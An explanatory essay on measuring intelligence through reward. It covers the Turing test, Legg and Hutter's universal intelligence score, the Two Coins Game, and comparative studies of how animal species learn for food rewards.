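# Measuring intelligence by how a system responds to rewards

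## Degrees of intelligence and two ways of responding to reward

Researchers sometimes want to compare the intelligence of very different systems, such as a rat, a culture of nerve cells, a computer program and a person. One approach is to give each system rewards, observe what it does, and place it on a scale accordingly. Psychologists have compared animal species by training them with food. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a universal intelligence score based on how much reward a system collects over many tasks. The biologist Michael Levin has proposed a scale of the ways a system can be influenced, which include reward and punishment.

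All of these proposals treat intelligence as a matter of degree, unlike the Turing test, the most famous test of machine intelligence. Much of the interest in measuring intelligence on a scale grew out of criticism of that test.

### Pass or fail

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) described an imitation game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to work out which is which. If the interrogator cannot tell, the machine passes what later writers called the Turing test.

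Some critics argue that passing the Turing test is not enough to show intelligence. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes by looking up every reply in a gigantic table of prepared answers. Few people would call it intelligent. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) point out that this objection applies to any test based only on outward behaviour, including their own. They accept this because they care about how well a system works.

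A more common complaint is that a machine could be intelligent without passing the test. The AI researcher John McCarthy (2007), in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, called the test one-sided because an intelligent machine might know too little about people to imitate one. A machine even has to hide its speed at arithmetic and fake typing errors to pass. The result also depends on the judges. In one contest, a judge mistook a human participant for a machine because the judge thought no human would know so much about Shakespeare.

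Better judges would fix some of these problems, but the test would still give only a pass or a fail. If ten programs all fail, their builders cannot tell which came closest, and if all ten pass, the test does not distinguish between them either. Legg and Hutter made this complaint in 2007, when no program was near passing an unrestricted version of the test and it therefore gave researchers little guidance.

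*Tests of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) surveys several graded replacements that researchers had suggested. Matt Mahoney proposed measuring how far a program can compress text. A program that predicts the next letter well needs fewer bits to record it, so compression reflects knowledge of the language and of the world. The best compressors of the time needed about 1.5 bits for each character of English, while people need about 1 bit. A company called Artificial Intelligence NV wanted to give conversational programs a language age as well as a yes-or-no verdict, using measures designed for children, such as vocabulary and length of utterance. Masum and colleagues suggested comparing programs in pairs and rating them as chess federations rate players. The three proposals produce different kinds of results (a number of bits, a developmental stage and a rating based on wins and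 losses), and none of them establishes which tasks matter. For example, a young child knows a great deal about getting around in the world but would be very bad at compressing an encyclopedia.

McCarthy rejected the yes-or-no question because intelligence involves many mechanisms, and researchers had learned to build only some of them. This reason had little to do with the Turing test. The page, a list of questions and answers for lay readers, revises a text that McCarthy (1998) had deposited under the same title. McCarthy answers "No" to the question of whether intelligence is a single thing, so that one can ask whether a machine is intelligent or not. In McCarthy's view, a program that does impressive work with the mechanisms it has should count as "somewhat intelligent". Elsewhere on the page, McCarthy wrote of "varying kinds and degrees" of intelligence in people, many animals and some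 machines.

### Degrees, lines and numbers

People who stop asking whether a system is intelligent often give it a score instead. This treats three claims as one, though each needs its own argument: that intelligence comes in degrees, that the degrees lie on one line, and that a number can measure positions on that line.

Intelligence can come in degrees without every system fitting on a single scale. McCarthy observed that the programs of the day had some abilities that children develop only as teenagers but lacked some that two-year-olds have. One system still ranks above another if it does at least as well on every task and better on some. If each does better on some tasks, as with such a program and a two-year-old, neither ranks above the other, so the ordering is partial and leaves many pairs unranked.

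The best evidence that intelligence can be measured on a single scale comes from tests on people. Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and took this as a sign of a general ability, *g*. Others, such as Louis Thurstone, who listed seven primary abilities, preferred to treat the abilities as separate. Many psychologists now combine the two views in a hierarchy with *g* at the top. But the correlation was found in human beings and need not hold for a program. Legg and Hutter describe a program with separate routines for completing patterns of shapes, continuing number sequences and solving verbal analogies, which could earn a respectable IQ and be nearly useless at anything else.

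The philosopher Gilbert Ryle objected to the idea of an amount of intelligence. It makes sense to ask how much a reservoir holds, because every stream that feeds it brings water, and an engineer can add up the contributions. Ryle thought intelligence was more like the efficiency of British Railways. An inspector can compare this year's punctuality, accident rate or timetables with last year's, or with those of the Belgian railways, often in figures, but can't add these figures up to get a total amount of efficiency.

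Ryle allowed that each species of intelligence has its degrees, so the objection doesn't affect the first claim, only the other two. A railway regulator could, for example, publish an index that gives punctuality half the weight and divides the rest among the other measures. The index would give each railway a single number and rank them, but another regulator with different weights might reverse the ranking, and no fact about trains would show which of them was right. All sets of positive weights would agree only if one railway were better on every measure. So a single score is possible, but whoever constructs it has to defend the weights, which is easier where abilities rise and fall together, as Spearman found in people.

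The philosopher Aaron Sloman (2002) takes a more radical view in *Architecture-Based Conceptions of Mind*. Sloman counts intelligence among the "cluster concepts", words for an ill-defined bundle of capabilities with no agreed core that a system must have. On this view, people argue endlessly over where to draw the boundary because the concept is confused, and experiments cannot settle the argument. Sloman proposes defining several narrower concepts that people can ask answerable questions about. Measures based on reward also define narrower concepts, but Sloman wanted to derive definitions from a system's internal architecture and thought that behaviour alone was not enough to base them on.

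Suppose that agents can be ranked by intelligence on a single line, and that everyone places agent C above B and B above A. The labels 1, 2 and 3 record this order, but so do 1, 2 and 300. The order alone therefore gives no meaning to the claim that C is as far above B as B is above A. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness has the same limit. It ranks minerals by which scratches which, and the gap in measured hardness between corundum at 9 and diamond at 10 is far wider than the gap between topaz at 8 and corundum. On the Celsius scale, equal steps do represent equal differences in temperature, so the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero marks only the freezing point of water.

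An IQ score is a relative measure that shows where a person stands within a group. Psychologists first computed it by dividing a child's mental age by the child's actual age and multiplying by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old scored 120. Test makers now fit the scores to a bell curve with a mean of 100. Legg and Hutter thought a relative measure unsuitable for machines, whose performance can differ by many orders of magnitude and whose population changes with every advance in technology. They wanted an absolute number and derived one from an earlier proposal of Hutter's that only ranked agents. However, converting a ranking into a number does not by itself ensure that equal differences in the number represent equal differences in intelligence.

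Even if intelligence comes in degrees, some yes-or-no questions about it can still make sense, because a graded quantity can have a threshold. Turing's example was an atomic pile, an early nuclear reactor. In a small pile, a neutron that enters from outside causes a disturbance that soon dies away. Above a critical size, the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. The behaviour changes in kind at that point, although size varies smoothly. Turing suggested that most human minds are "subcritical", because an idea put to them produces on average less than one idea in reply, while a few minds go on to produce whole theories. He admitted that this was no proof. The example does show that a defensible threshold needs a change in the system at that point, unlike the pass mark of an exam, which examiners can put where they like.

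### Agent, environment and reward

Legg and Hutter wanted to compare very different systems, so they needed a test that assumes little about the system being tested. They condensed psychologists' definitions of human intelligence into one: the ability of an agent to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Here, an agent is any system that receives signals and acts, and its environment is whatever it acts on.

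The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which signals how good the agent's situation is. The agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the observation "cold" comes with a reward of 0, "warm" with 1 and "hot" with 0.3. A punishment is a negative reward, but on their scale, which runs from 0 to 1, a low reward serves as punishment. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI concerned with learning from rewards which actions to take, uses the same loop.

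The definition mentions goals, so the agent needs a way to get one. A designer could build the goal in, but then each agent would have only one. A tester could explain the goal in words, which works with people but hardly at all with a dog or a cat. Reward avoids both problems. The agent's goal is always to collect more reward, but the tester can make it pursue any task by choosing what earns the reward, just as an animal trainer uses the same treats to teach many tricks. To set a new task, the tester only has to change the environment.

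Testing a system with rewards also avoids the need to decide whether it has goals. In a 2016 essay, which Andy Matuschak summarises in *Rich Sutton*, the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton argues that whether a thermostat has a goal depends on what the observer finds useful. A resident does best to think of it as trying to keep the house at a certain temperature, while a repairer does best to think of its mechanism. A tester who supplies rewards can leave the question open and observe what the system does. However, what the tester calls a reward may not be one to the system, just as food is no reward to an animal that has just eaten. Legg and Hutter concede that in people the evaluation happens internally, as with the pain of touching something hot. They still place reward in the environment, because an agent in full control of its own reward could set it to the maximum.

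Turing proposed training machines this way in 1950. He wanted to program something like a child's mind and then educate it, instead of programming an adult mind. In the simplest "child machine", events just before a punishment signal become less likely to recur, and events just before a reward signal become more likely to. This definition doesn't assume that the machine has feelings. Turing built one such machine and taught it a few things, but his method was "too unorthodox" for the experiment to count as a success.

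Turing also recognised that rewards convey little information. If they are the teacher's only way to communicate, the pupil receives at most about one bit from each yes-or-no signal. Twenty such signals can pick out one behaviour among about a million, but teaching a poem would take far more. Turing gave the example of a child who had to discover the text of "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for each wrong guess, and who would end up very sore. He therefore wanted other, "unemotional" channels to carry instructions. In Legg and Hutter's loop, observations can carry them.

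### What a reward test measures

Turing's rule for the child machine describes trainability by reward, which is whether, and how readily, a system's behaviour changes when some of its actions are rewarded. Legg and Hutter use a reward score, which is how much reward a system collects over a set of tasks. These two properties can differ widely, as a small example shows.

In Legg and Hutter's Two Coins Game, the environment tosses two 50-cent coins in each round. Before the coins settle, the agent guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will come up. A correct guess wins both coins, for a reward of $1, and a wrong guess wins nothing. The agent then observes how the coins fell.

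With two fair coins, one head comes up half the time, and no heads and two heads each come up a quarter of the time. An agent that always guesses 1 therefore earns 50 cents a round on average, and no strategy can do better. An agent that guesses at random earns 33 cents. But always guessing 1 requires no learning, so a system that can't learn could still get the top score.

If each coin instead lands heads 90% of the time, two heads come up with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, one head with probability 0.18 and no heads with probability 0.01. Always guessing 1, which was the best possible strategy when the coins were fair, now earns 18 cents on average, less than random guessing. Random guessing earns 33 cents whatever the coins' bias, because the agent picks each guess a third of the time and the three probabilities add up to one. An agent that learns to guess 2 approaches 81 cents.

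The coins have to be quite unfair before this happens. If each lands heads with probability *p*, guessing 1 wins with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*) and guessing 2 wins with probability *p*², so guessing 2 is better only when *p* exceeds two thirds. With coins that land heads 60% of the time, always guessing 1 is still the best strategy, and a tester could not tell from the score that the agent had learned nothing.

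To find out whether an agent responds to reward, the tester has to change what earns the reward, not just the bias of the coins. Since the agent sees the coins, a designer could give it a fixed rule to guess whatever number of heads has come up most often. This agent would adapt to a change in bias while ignoring the money. The tester could expose it by paying for a correct guess at the number of tails while the coins still favour heads. The long-run earnings per round are then as follows.

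| Agent | Fair coins | 90% heads | 90% heads, tails pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses 1 | $0.50 | $0.18 | $0.18 |
| Guesses at random | $0.33 | $0.33 | $0.33 |
| Guesses the commonest number of heads | $0.50 | $0.81 | $0.01 |
| Learns from reward which guess pays | $0.50 | $0.81 | $0.81 |

Three of the four agents tie on fair coins. The two adaptive agents score differently only in the last column, where the one that counts heads keeps guessing 2 and almost never wins. A high reward score in a single environment is therefore poor evidence that an agent is trainable, and even high scores in several environments are weak evidence if the same actions earn reward in all of them.

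Comparisons of trainability also depend on how long the test lasts. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round with one that explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 every time. After 100 rounds, the quick agent has about 90 and the explorer has 36. The explorer catches up at round 640 and leads by 936 to 900 after 1,000 rounds. Testers who stop at rounds 500 and 700 will therefore rank the agents in opposite orders. The same ambiguity arises when asking whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, since the child may learn faster but the adult currently makes fewer mistakes.

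A further difficulty with animals is that the experimenter cannot explain the task. The animal has to learn from the rewards both what the task is and how to do it, and a low score does not show which of the two went wrong. A low score may also reflect the sense being tested rather than a general failure to learn, since rats learn some relationships much more easily by smell than through their other senses.

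## Ranking animal species by how they learn for food

In the 1890s, psychologists began to compare species by training them with food. Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in "puzzle boxes" and put food outside. A cat could open the box by pulling a loop of string or pressing a lever. At first a cat clawed and bit at everything until it happened to release the door. Thorndike put the cat back many times and recorded how long each escape took. The times fell gradually, which suggested that success had strengthened a habit and that the cat had not suddenly understood the latch.

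Thorndike gave similar tasks to fishes, chickens, dogs and monkeys. Bitterman (1975), in *The Comparative Analysis of Learning*, recounts that the monkeys seemed to learn more and faster than the cats, but all the animals learned in much the same way. Thorndike suggested that the underlying process might be the same in every species, including people. If so, species differ only in how much or how fast they learn, and researchers might be able to rank them by counting the trials each needs to learn a task.

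*Vertebrate Intelligence* (Thomas, 1986) describes a large experiment from 1954 in which Harold Fink compared species using a maze with four alleys. Fink put food at the end of the first alley. Once an animal had made ten errorless trials in a row, Fink moved the food to the second alley, and so on. The subjects were 9 pigs, 10 dogs, 10 cats, 10 chickens, 20 rats, 45 turtles and tortoises, a goat, a rabbit and 50 blindfolded college students, who traced a small version of the maze with a finger. Fink counted trials and errors in three ways, and the average of the three ranked people first, followed by pigs, dogs, eastern painted turtles, the goat, chickens, rats, the rabbit, cats and the other turtles.

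Fink knew that the species differed in more than learning ability and tried to compensate. Fink gave turtles 30 minutes for each trial and dogs 1.3 minutes. But an animal that takes longer to reach the food has more trouble connecting the food with the turn that led to it, so the extra time did not remove the turtles' handicap. Fink also fed the animals their whole daily ration in the maze, which suits dogs, who eat most of their food at once, better than rats, who nibble all day. Every species eventually learned all four alleys, so the maze showed no difference in what they could learn. Thomas argues against comparing species by the number of trials they need.

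### Learning to learn

An alternative is to compare each animal with itself. In serial reversal learning, the animal faces two panels, A and B, and pressing A brings food. Once it reliably chooses A, the experimenter switches the food to B without warning. After a run of errors, the animal comes to prefer B, and the experimenter switches the food back to A. A typical experiment includes about 20 reversals.

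The important measure is how the number of errors changes from one reversal to the next. An animal that treats each reversal as a new task makes about as many errors on the twentieth as on the first. The best an animal can do is one error per reversal, because it cannot know that the rewarded choice has switched until its usual choice goes unrewarded. A species that has trouble seeing or pressing the panels will be slow throughout, but comparing its later reversals with its early ones should still show any improvement.

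In the spatial version, food moves between the left and right panels. In the visual version, it moves between panels that look different, such as a black one and a white one, while the experimenter shuffles their positions at random. The visual version is harder in one respect, because the animal also has to learn to ignore position.

Harry Harlow tested monkeys on new problems instead of reversals. He showed a monkey two different objects, one of which always had food under it. After a few trials, usually six, he replaced them with a new pair, and the monkeys went through more than 300 pairs. A monkey can only guess on the first trial with a new pair, but it can get the second right by choosing the same object again if it found food and the other if it didn't. At the start of the series, Harlow's monkeys did little better than chance on the second trial, but by the end they were right about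 97% of the time. Harlow called this acquired skill a learning set.

An animal that follows the same rule, repeating a choice that was rewarded and abandoning one that wasn't, also makes only one error in a reversal. Both procedures therefore measure whether an animal gets better at learning from rewards with training. When psychologists tested several mammals on learning sets with visible objects, the species ranked roughly as expected, with rhesus monkeys near the top, cats lower down and rats near the bottom.

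### Ratlike and fishlike animals

Bitterman doubted Thorndike's view that learning works the same way in all animals. *The Evolution of Intelligence* (Bitterman, 1965) reported that experiments on animals from fish to monkeys had found qualitative differences in how they learn. For example, when the rewarded choice was repeatedly reversed, rats adapted faster over the series, while fish took about as long each time.

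Bitterman paired reversals with a second procedure, probability learning. One option pays on, say, 70% of trials and the other on the remaining 30%, in random order. An animal that always picks the better option wins 70% of the time. An animal that matches its choices to the odds, picking the better option on 70% of trials, wins only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. Rats tended to settle on the better option and fish tended to match. (People often match too, so "ratlike" does not simply mean "clever".)

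Bitterman labelled each species' performance ratlike or fishlike on spatial and visual versions of both tasks.

| Animal | Spatial reversal | Visual reversal | Spatial probability | Visual probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monkey | Ratlike | Ratlike | Ratlike | Ratlike |
| Rat | Ratlike | Ratlike | Ratlike | Ratlike |
| Pigeon | Ratlike | Ratlike | Ratlike | Fishlike |
| Turtle | Ratlike | Fishlike | Ratlike | Fishlike |
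| Fish | Fishlike | Fishlike | Fishlike | Fishlike |

The results rank the animals, because each animal is ratlike on every task where the animals below it are. Only monkeys and rats tie. The results do not divide the animals into two groups, since pigeons and turtles are ratlike on some tasks but not others. A ranking was not guaranteed. If turtles had been ratlike only on visual tasks and pigeons only on spatial ones, neither would have ranked above the other.

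Bitterman described this as ascending a "phyletic scale", and in 1969 William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell objected that no such scale exists. Living species are the tips of a branching tree. A goldfish is not an ancestor of a rat, so comparing them cannot show how the rat's abilities evolved. This objection does not affect the ranking of performances, but further experiments overturned that ranking. Thomas reports that reptiles and fish in those experiments also showed some improvement on both kinds of reversal.

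Another of Bitterman's contrasts, between how rats and goldfish respond when a reward shrinks, lasted longer. In an experiment by Leo Crespi in 1942, rats ran down an alley for 256 food pellets. When the reward dropped to 16 pellets, they came to run more slowly than rats that had only ever received 16. Goldfish that swam for 40 worms and then received only 4 did not slow down, even though goldfish that had always received 4 swam more slowly than those on 40. The rats seemed to have expected the larger reward and been disappointed, while the fish seemed only to have formed a habit.

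### Macphail's hypothesis

The psychologist Euan Macphail reviewed many such experiments and concluded that none had established a difference in intelligence between any two non-human vertebrates. In *The comparative psychology of intelligence* (1987), he proposed that psychologists should therefore adopt the hypothesis that there is no difference, either in kind or in amount. On this view, a goldfish and a chimpanzee are equally intelligent. People are the exception because they have a specialised ability to acquire language, which helps them solve problems of every sort.

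The argument rests on what Bitterman called contextual variables. An animal may fail a task because it is not hungry enough, cannot easily see or smell the cues, or finds the response awkward. Experimenters cannot remove these differences by treating the species alike, because it makes no sense to call a fish and a rat equally hungry. Bitterman proposed varying the conditions systematically. If fish fail a task at every level of food deprivation and rats pass it across a wide range, hunger is an unlikely explanation. This requires repeating the experiment for each variable, which Macphail found researchers had rarely done.

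In a maze with arms radiating from a centre, a rat collects food from each arm and rarely returns to one it has emptied. Pigeons did badly in a 1981 study, and the researchers inferred that pigeons have a poor memory for places. In 1985, Macphail suggested that the conditions were to blame. That same year, William Roberts and Nelly Van Veldhuizen changed the maze and the training, and their pigeons did as well as the rats in the earlier study.

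The disappointment effect also depends on how it is tested. Rats do not show it in an alley when the experimenter replaces a strong sugar solution with a weak one, but they do show it when they press a bar for the same solutions. Macphail argued that the effect's absence in goldfish is weak evidence about how goldfish learn, since the type of food and the response can make it disappear in rats.

Macphail also suggested why vertebrates might have ended up alike. An animal that links two events when one reliably follows the other can often discover what causes what. Causes precede effects in every habitat, so every species would benefit from this ability.

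### The replies

The journal printed the article with about thirty replies, most of them critical. Bitterman's reply was among the strongest because it relied on a pattern of results instead of a single failure. Monkeys, chimpanzees, rats and two marsupial species show the disappointment effect. Goldfish do not, even though experimenters have tried pellets, live worms and liquid food and measured several responses. Toads gave results like those of goldfish, and so did painted turtles on related tests. If unsuitable conditions caused the failures, there would be little reason to expect them to match how closely the species are related. Macphail suggested that fish may barely notice the after-effects of different amounts of food, but admitted that the range of foods tried made this less plausible.

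James Kalat questioned where the burden of proof lay. One can assume that all species are equally intelligent until someone shows otherwise, or that frogs cannot perform a complex task until someone shows that they can. These assumptions conflict, and Macphail took the second approach to language, assuming that animals lack it until proved otherwise. Juan Delius compared the reasoning behind the hypothesis of equal intelligence to that of tobacco companies, which moved from "nobody has proved that cigarettes affect health" to "cigarettes do not affect health". This criticism is sound if the hypothesis is meant as a statement of fact, and Macphail conceded that there was far too little evidence to adopt it with confidence. The hypothesis is still somewhat useful as a warning, because many differences that psychologists once announced disappeared on retesting.

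Other critics thought the definition of intelligence had become too narrow. Kalat imagined visitors from another planet who compare an abacus, a slide rule and a computer, and dismiss the computer's advantages as mere differences in input and output. What remains is the same in all three, but it isn't very interesting. Similarly, Sara Shettleworth argued that an animal able to learn about only a few aspects of its surroundings is less intelligent than one that can learn about many. Macphail replied that this was a matter of perception, and that blind people are no less intelligent than sighted people. But his reply does not address Shettleworth's further point that animals associate some pairs of events much more readily than others, even when they perceive all of them well.

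Patricia Goldman-Rakic and Todd Preuss objected to the habit of revising a task until the failing species passes. The revision may remove an unfair obstacle, but it may also let the animal succeed without the ability that the original task tested. Timothy Johnston noted that the pigeons in the revised maze had needed both coloured cards as landmarks and graduated training of up to 200 trials, while rats needed neither. He also cited an experiment in which pigeons flew between perches instead of walking along alleys, and they matched the rats without any of the special training. The birds had a good memory for places, and walking through a maze was a poor way to test it.

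Thomas proposed controlling for hunger, perception and movement by giving a species increasingly demanding tasks, from habituation to abstract concepts, while keeping the food, the kind of cues and the response the same. If an animal passed one level and failed the next, Thomas reasoned, the cause must be the intellectual demand. Macphail answered with an experiment in which pigeons chose between red and green, some by pecking at lit keys and others by pecking at lit food trays. The birds with trays made slightly more errors learning the first choice but far fewer over a series of reversals. Holding the apparatus constant is therefore not enough, because the same detail can have little effect at one level and a large effect at the next.

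### Which task did the animal learn?

Even with a suitable apparatus, an animal may fail only because it never found out what the task was, as Legg and Hutter noted. Thomas ran into this problem with rats. In each of 300 problems, the rats had five trials with a set of stimuli, and food was always at the odd one out. A rat that understood this could choose correctly on the first trial. The rats stayed at chance on first trials throughout, but soon did better than chance on second trials.

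Thomas concluded that the rats had learned to find out quickly which particular stimulus led to food in each problem, and had shown no grasp of oddity. Macphail accepted the description but not the implication that rats lack the concept. The particular stimulus may have been a more noticeable cue than its oddness, and a rat that relied on it still got plenty of food. The rats had found a good solution to a slightly different task from the one Thomas had in mind. To test for the concept, Macphail suggested showing each set of stimuli just once, so that only oddity could predict the food.

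Learning sets and serial reversals reduce this difficulty because an animal on its two-hundredth problem has had many chances to discover what earns food. Improvement is therefore fairly easy to interpret, but if an animal doesn't improve, the tester still cannot tell whether it failed to find the rule or failed to apply it.

More recent experiments test which cue an animal uses. *Reversal Learning in Rats (Rattus norvegicus) and Pigeons (Columba livia)* describes a test in which the rewarded option switches once, halfway through every session. Pigeons start choosing the second option before the switch and keep returning to the first option afterwards. They seem to rely on the time or the number of trials so far, although they would get more rewards by relying on whether their last choice was rewarded. Rats rely more on the last outcome and make few of these errors. The pigeons correctly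 learn that the switch comes around the middle of the session, but this is less useful than what the rats learn.

### Thirty-six species and two tasks

Most of these experiments compared two or three species, often from different laboratories. In *The Evolution of Self-Control* (2014), Evan MacLean and colleagues coordinated tests of 567 animals from 36 species, including apes, monkeys, lemurs, elephants, dogs, rodents and birds. The tests used food rewards but measured whether an animal could resist an obvious or previously successful action.

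In one task, the experimenter repeatedly hid food in the same container and let the animal retrieve it. The experimenter then moved the food to a different container while the animal watched, and the animal had to resist searching the old one. In the other task, the animal first learned to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder. The experimenter then switched to a transparent cylinder, and the animal had to go around to the open end again instead of bumping into the wall in front of the visible food.

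Species that did well on one task tended to do well on the other. Absolute brain volume predicted the scores better than brain volume relative to body size. Among primates, species with a more varied diet also did better, while social group size made no clear difference.

This is much better evidence for a ranking than Fink's, because many laboratories followed the same procedures and the scores agreed across two tasks. But both tasks require restraint, so they cover only a small part of intelligence, and the old confounds still apply. A hungrier animal may find it harder not to lunge at visible food, and an animal that has met glass or clear plastic before has an advantage with the cylinder. The link with brain size also has clear exceptions. In a 2016 study by Can Kabadayi and colleagues, ravens did as well on the cylinder task as great apes, which have far larger brains.

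### Mice and people in the same maze

People usually learn laboratory tasks so much faster than mice that comparing them is uninformative. In the standard task of choosing between two options, mice need days to learn what people learn in seconds. In *Humans and Mice Navigate Mazes Alike. Can AI Beat Them?*, Guimarães, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a task that mice learn nearly as fast as people do.

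The mice came from an earlier experiment, in which they explored a maze of repeatedly forking corridors in complete darkness, with water in one place. Guimarães and colleagues built a virtual version for people and limited their view to a tile and a half ahead, to imitate a mouse feeling its way. People earned money for reaching the same place, and also for returning to the start, which mice do without a reward. Nobody told them where the rewards were or how to earn them, so they had to discover the task as the mice did.

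In an hour, the people collected 16.4 rewards on average and the mice 18.6, although the people varied more. Five of the 17 people and three of the ten mice suddenly began to move through the maze much more efficiently. Both species found their way back more quickly than they had found the reward, even on their first trip. The mice took 8.1 minutes to reach the water and 4.5 to return, and the people took 6.4 minutes to reach their reward and 1.8 to return.

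Once people knew the route, they mostly stopped exploring, while mice continued. Some people followed the wall all the way round, a trick they already knew for escaping from mazes. This slowed them down, although prior knowledge usually gives people an advantage in such comparisons.

Mice and people earned nearly equal rewards, but this does not show that they are equally good at learning mazes. The experimenters set the walking speed in the virtual maze, and a faster setting would probably have given people more rewards per hour. Water may also motivate a mouse more or less strongly than a small payment motivates a person. The sudden improvements and the quick return home are more informative because they show how learning progressed and depend less on speed.

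### What kind of ordering survives

None of these experiments supports a scale on which one species is twice as intelligent as another. Replying to Macphail, Craig Nagoshi borrowed two requirements from research on human cultures: a test has to measure the same ability in both groups, and a given score has to represent the same amount of that ability in each. Trials, errors and rewards per hour don't meet the second requirement across species, so the size of a gap between two species' scores means very little.

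Horace Barlow suggested a measure that might work better. It compares the number of examples an animal needs to detect that two events go together with the smallest number a perfect statistician would need. An animal that needs 40 examples when 10 would be enough is 25% efficient. This scale has a fixed maximum and a meaningful zero, but it covers only one ability, and Macphail was unsure how anyone would carry out the measurement.

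A ranking by overall intelligence would also require different abilities to rise and fall together, as Spearman found in people. The evidence from animals is limited. Robert Tryon bred rats to be good or bad at running a food maze. When Lloyd Searle later tested their descendants on a range of tasks, the "dull" rats equalled or beat the "bright" ones on more than half of them. But Searle had only ten rats in each group. In 2003, Louis Matzel and colleagues gave more than fifty mice five different learning tasks and found positive correlations between them, with a general factor that accounted for over a third of the variation. But a factor that explains why some mice do better than others need not explain differences between mice and pigeons.

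Ranking species by how they learn for food gives only a partial ordering, in which even people do not rank above every other species. Delius reported that pigeons outperform people at recognising rotated shapes, a common task in IQ tests. The ordering is also provisional because it depends on failures, and a species may fail a task only because nobody has yet found the right food, cue or response.

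Narrower rankings are more defensible, as long as they state the test conditions. Rhesus monkeys form learning sets far more readily than rats when the cues are visible objects. When the cues are smells, rodents perform much closer to primates, as Donald Dewsbury pointed out in another reply to Macphail.

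## Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence score

Legg and Hutter defined a score that covers every task a computer could set, whereas rankings of animals hold up best when they cover one ability under stated conditions. In *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (2005), Legg and Hutter set out to write a formula for their informal definition of intelligence, which is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

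To do this, they had to decide how to measure success in a single environment, which environments to include, and how much each should count.

### Success in one environment

The total reward an agent collects can fail to measure its success, because the agent and its environment may interact forever. An agent that earns 0.1 in every cycle and one that earns 0.9 would then both collect an infinite total.

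Researchers in reinforcement learning usually avoid this problem by discounting future rewards. They choose a number γ between 0 and 1 and multiply a reward *i* cycles ahead by γⁱ. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts as about 0.42 if it is ten cycles away and about 0.004 if it is 100 away. An agent with this discount rate has little reason to plan more than about 20 cycles ahead. Legg and Hutter objected that for any such limit, some task requires looking further. For example, looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. They also wanted a single definition of intelligence, and each choice of γ would give a different one.

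They decided instead to include only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. For example, an environment might offer at most 1/2 in the first cycle, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. Each environment's rewards then determine how much early success matters, so no one has to choose a discount rate. The cap also stops an environment with very large rewards from outweighing all the others.

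Legg and Hutter write V(π, μ) for the expected total reward of agent π in environment μ. "Expected" means the average over all the ways chance could affect the interaction. V is always between 0 and 1.

### Which environments to include

Legg and Hutter consider flexibility essential to intelligence, so they wanted their score to include as many environments as possible. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but it lacked this flexibility. If someone had changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still have been a strong player, while Deep Blue would have been useless until its engineers reprogrammed it.

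Legg and Hutter included only computable environments, in which a program can calculate the probability of each observation and reward from what has happened so far. They could not include every mathematically possible environment because most have no finite description, so no computer could run them as tests, and most have little structure for an agent to learn. Computable environments can still involve chance. A fair coin is computable because a very short program can calculate that heads has a probability of one half, even though no program can predict the tosses.

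Some critics object that the real universe may not be computable. Legg and Hutter reply that no known law of physics is incomputable. Even if physicists found one, computable approximations would still describe most situations extremely well. An agent that succeeded in computable environments would therefore probably succeed in the real world too.

### Why simpler environments count more

There are infinitely many computable environments, so they cannot all have the same weight, or the weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter based the weights on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

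IQ tests already reward people for using this principle. Almost everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. But the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for *k* = 1 to 4, and its next value is 58. The test counts 10 as correct because "add 2 each time" is a simpler rule.

An intelligent choice can still turn out badly. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" The player gets the note only by saying yes. After a dozen rounds, any sensible player has learned to say yes. But in the thirteenth round, the questioner shoots anyone who says yes. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. A good test should therefore reward the use of Occam's razor on average, even though the razor will sometimes fail.

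Legg and Hutter measured simplicity using Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object. A string of a trillion zeros has a low complexity, because a short program can print 0 a trillion times. A string of a million digits generated by coin tosses, such as 111010110000010…, would almost certainly have a high complexity, because it would have no pattern to exploit and the program would have to contain more or less the whole string.

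A counting argument shows that most strings can't be shortened by much. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs more than ten bits shorter than *n*. Since each program produces at most one string, fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. The exact length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language, or reference machine, and changing the language can change the ranking of agents.

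The complexity K(μ) of an environment μ is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that calculates its probabilities. Legg and Hutter give the environment a weight of 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit of complexity halves the weight. A 10-bit environment has a weight of about one thousandth, and a 20-bit environment about one millionth.

A complex environment can be easy. Legg and Hutter imagine one with intricate observations that gives every agent the maximum reward, even an agent that does nothing. They weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty because Occam's razor is about which explanation of the world to prefer, regardless of how hard it is to find a good strategy.

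### The formula

The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

where the sum covers every computable environment μ whose total reward cannot exceed 1. In words: take the agent's expected total reward in each environment, multiply it by that environment's weight, and add up the results. The symbol Υ is a capital upsilon.

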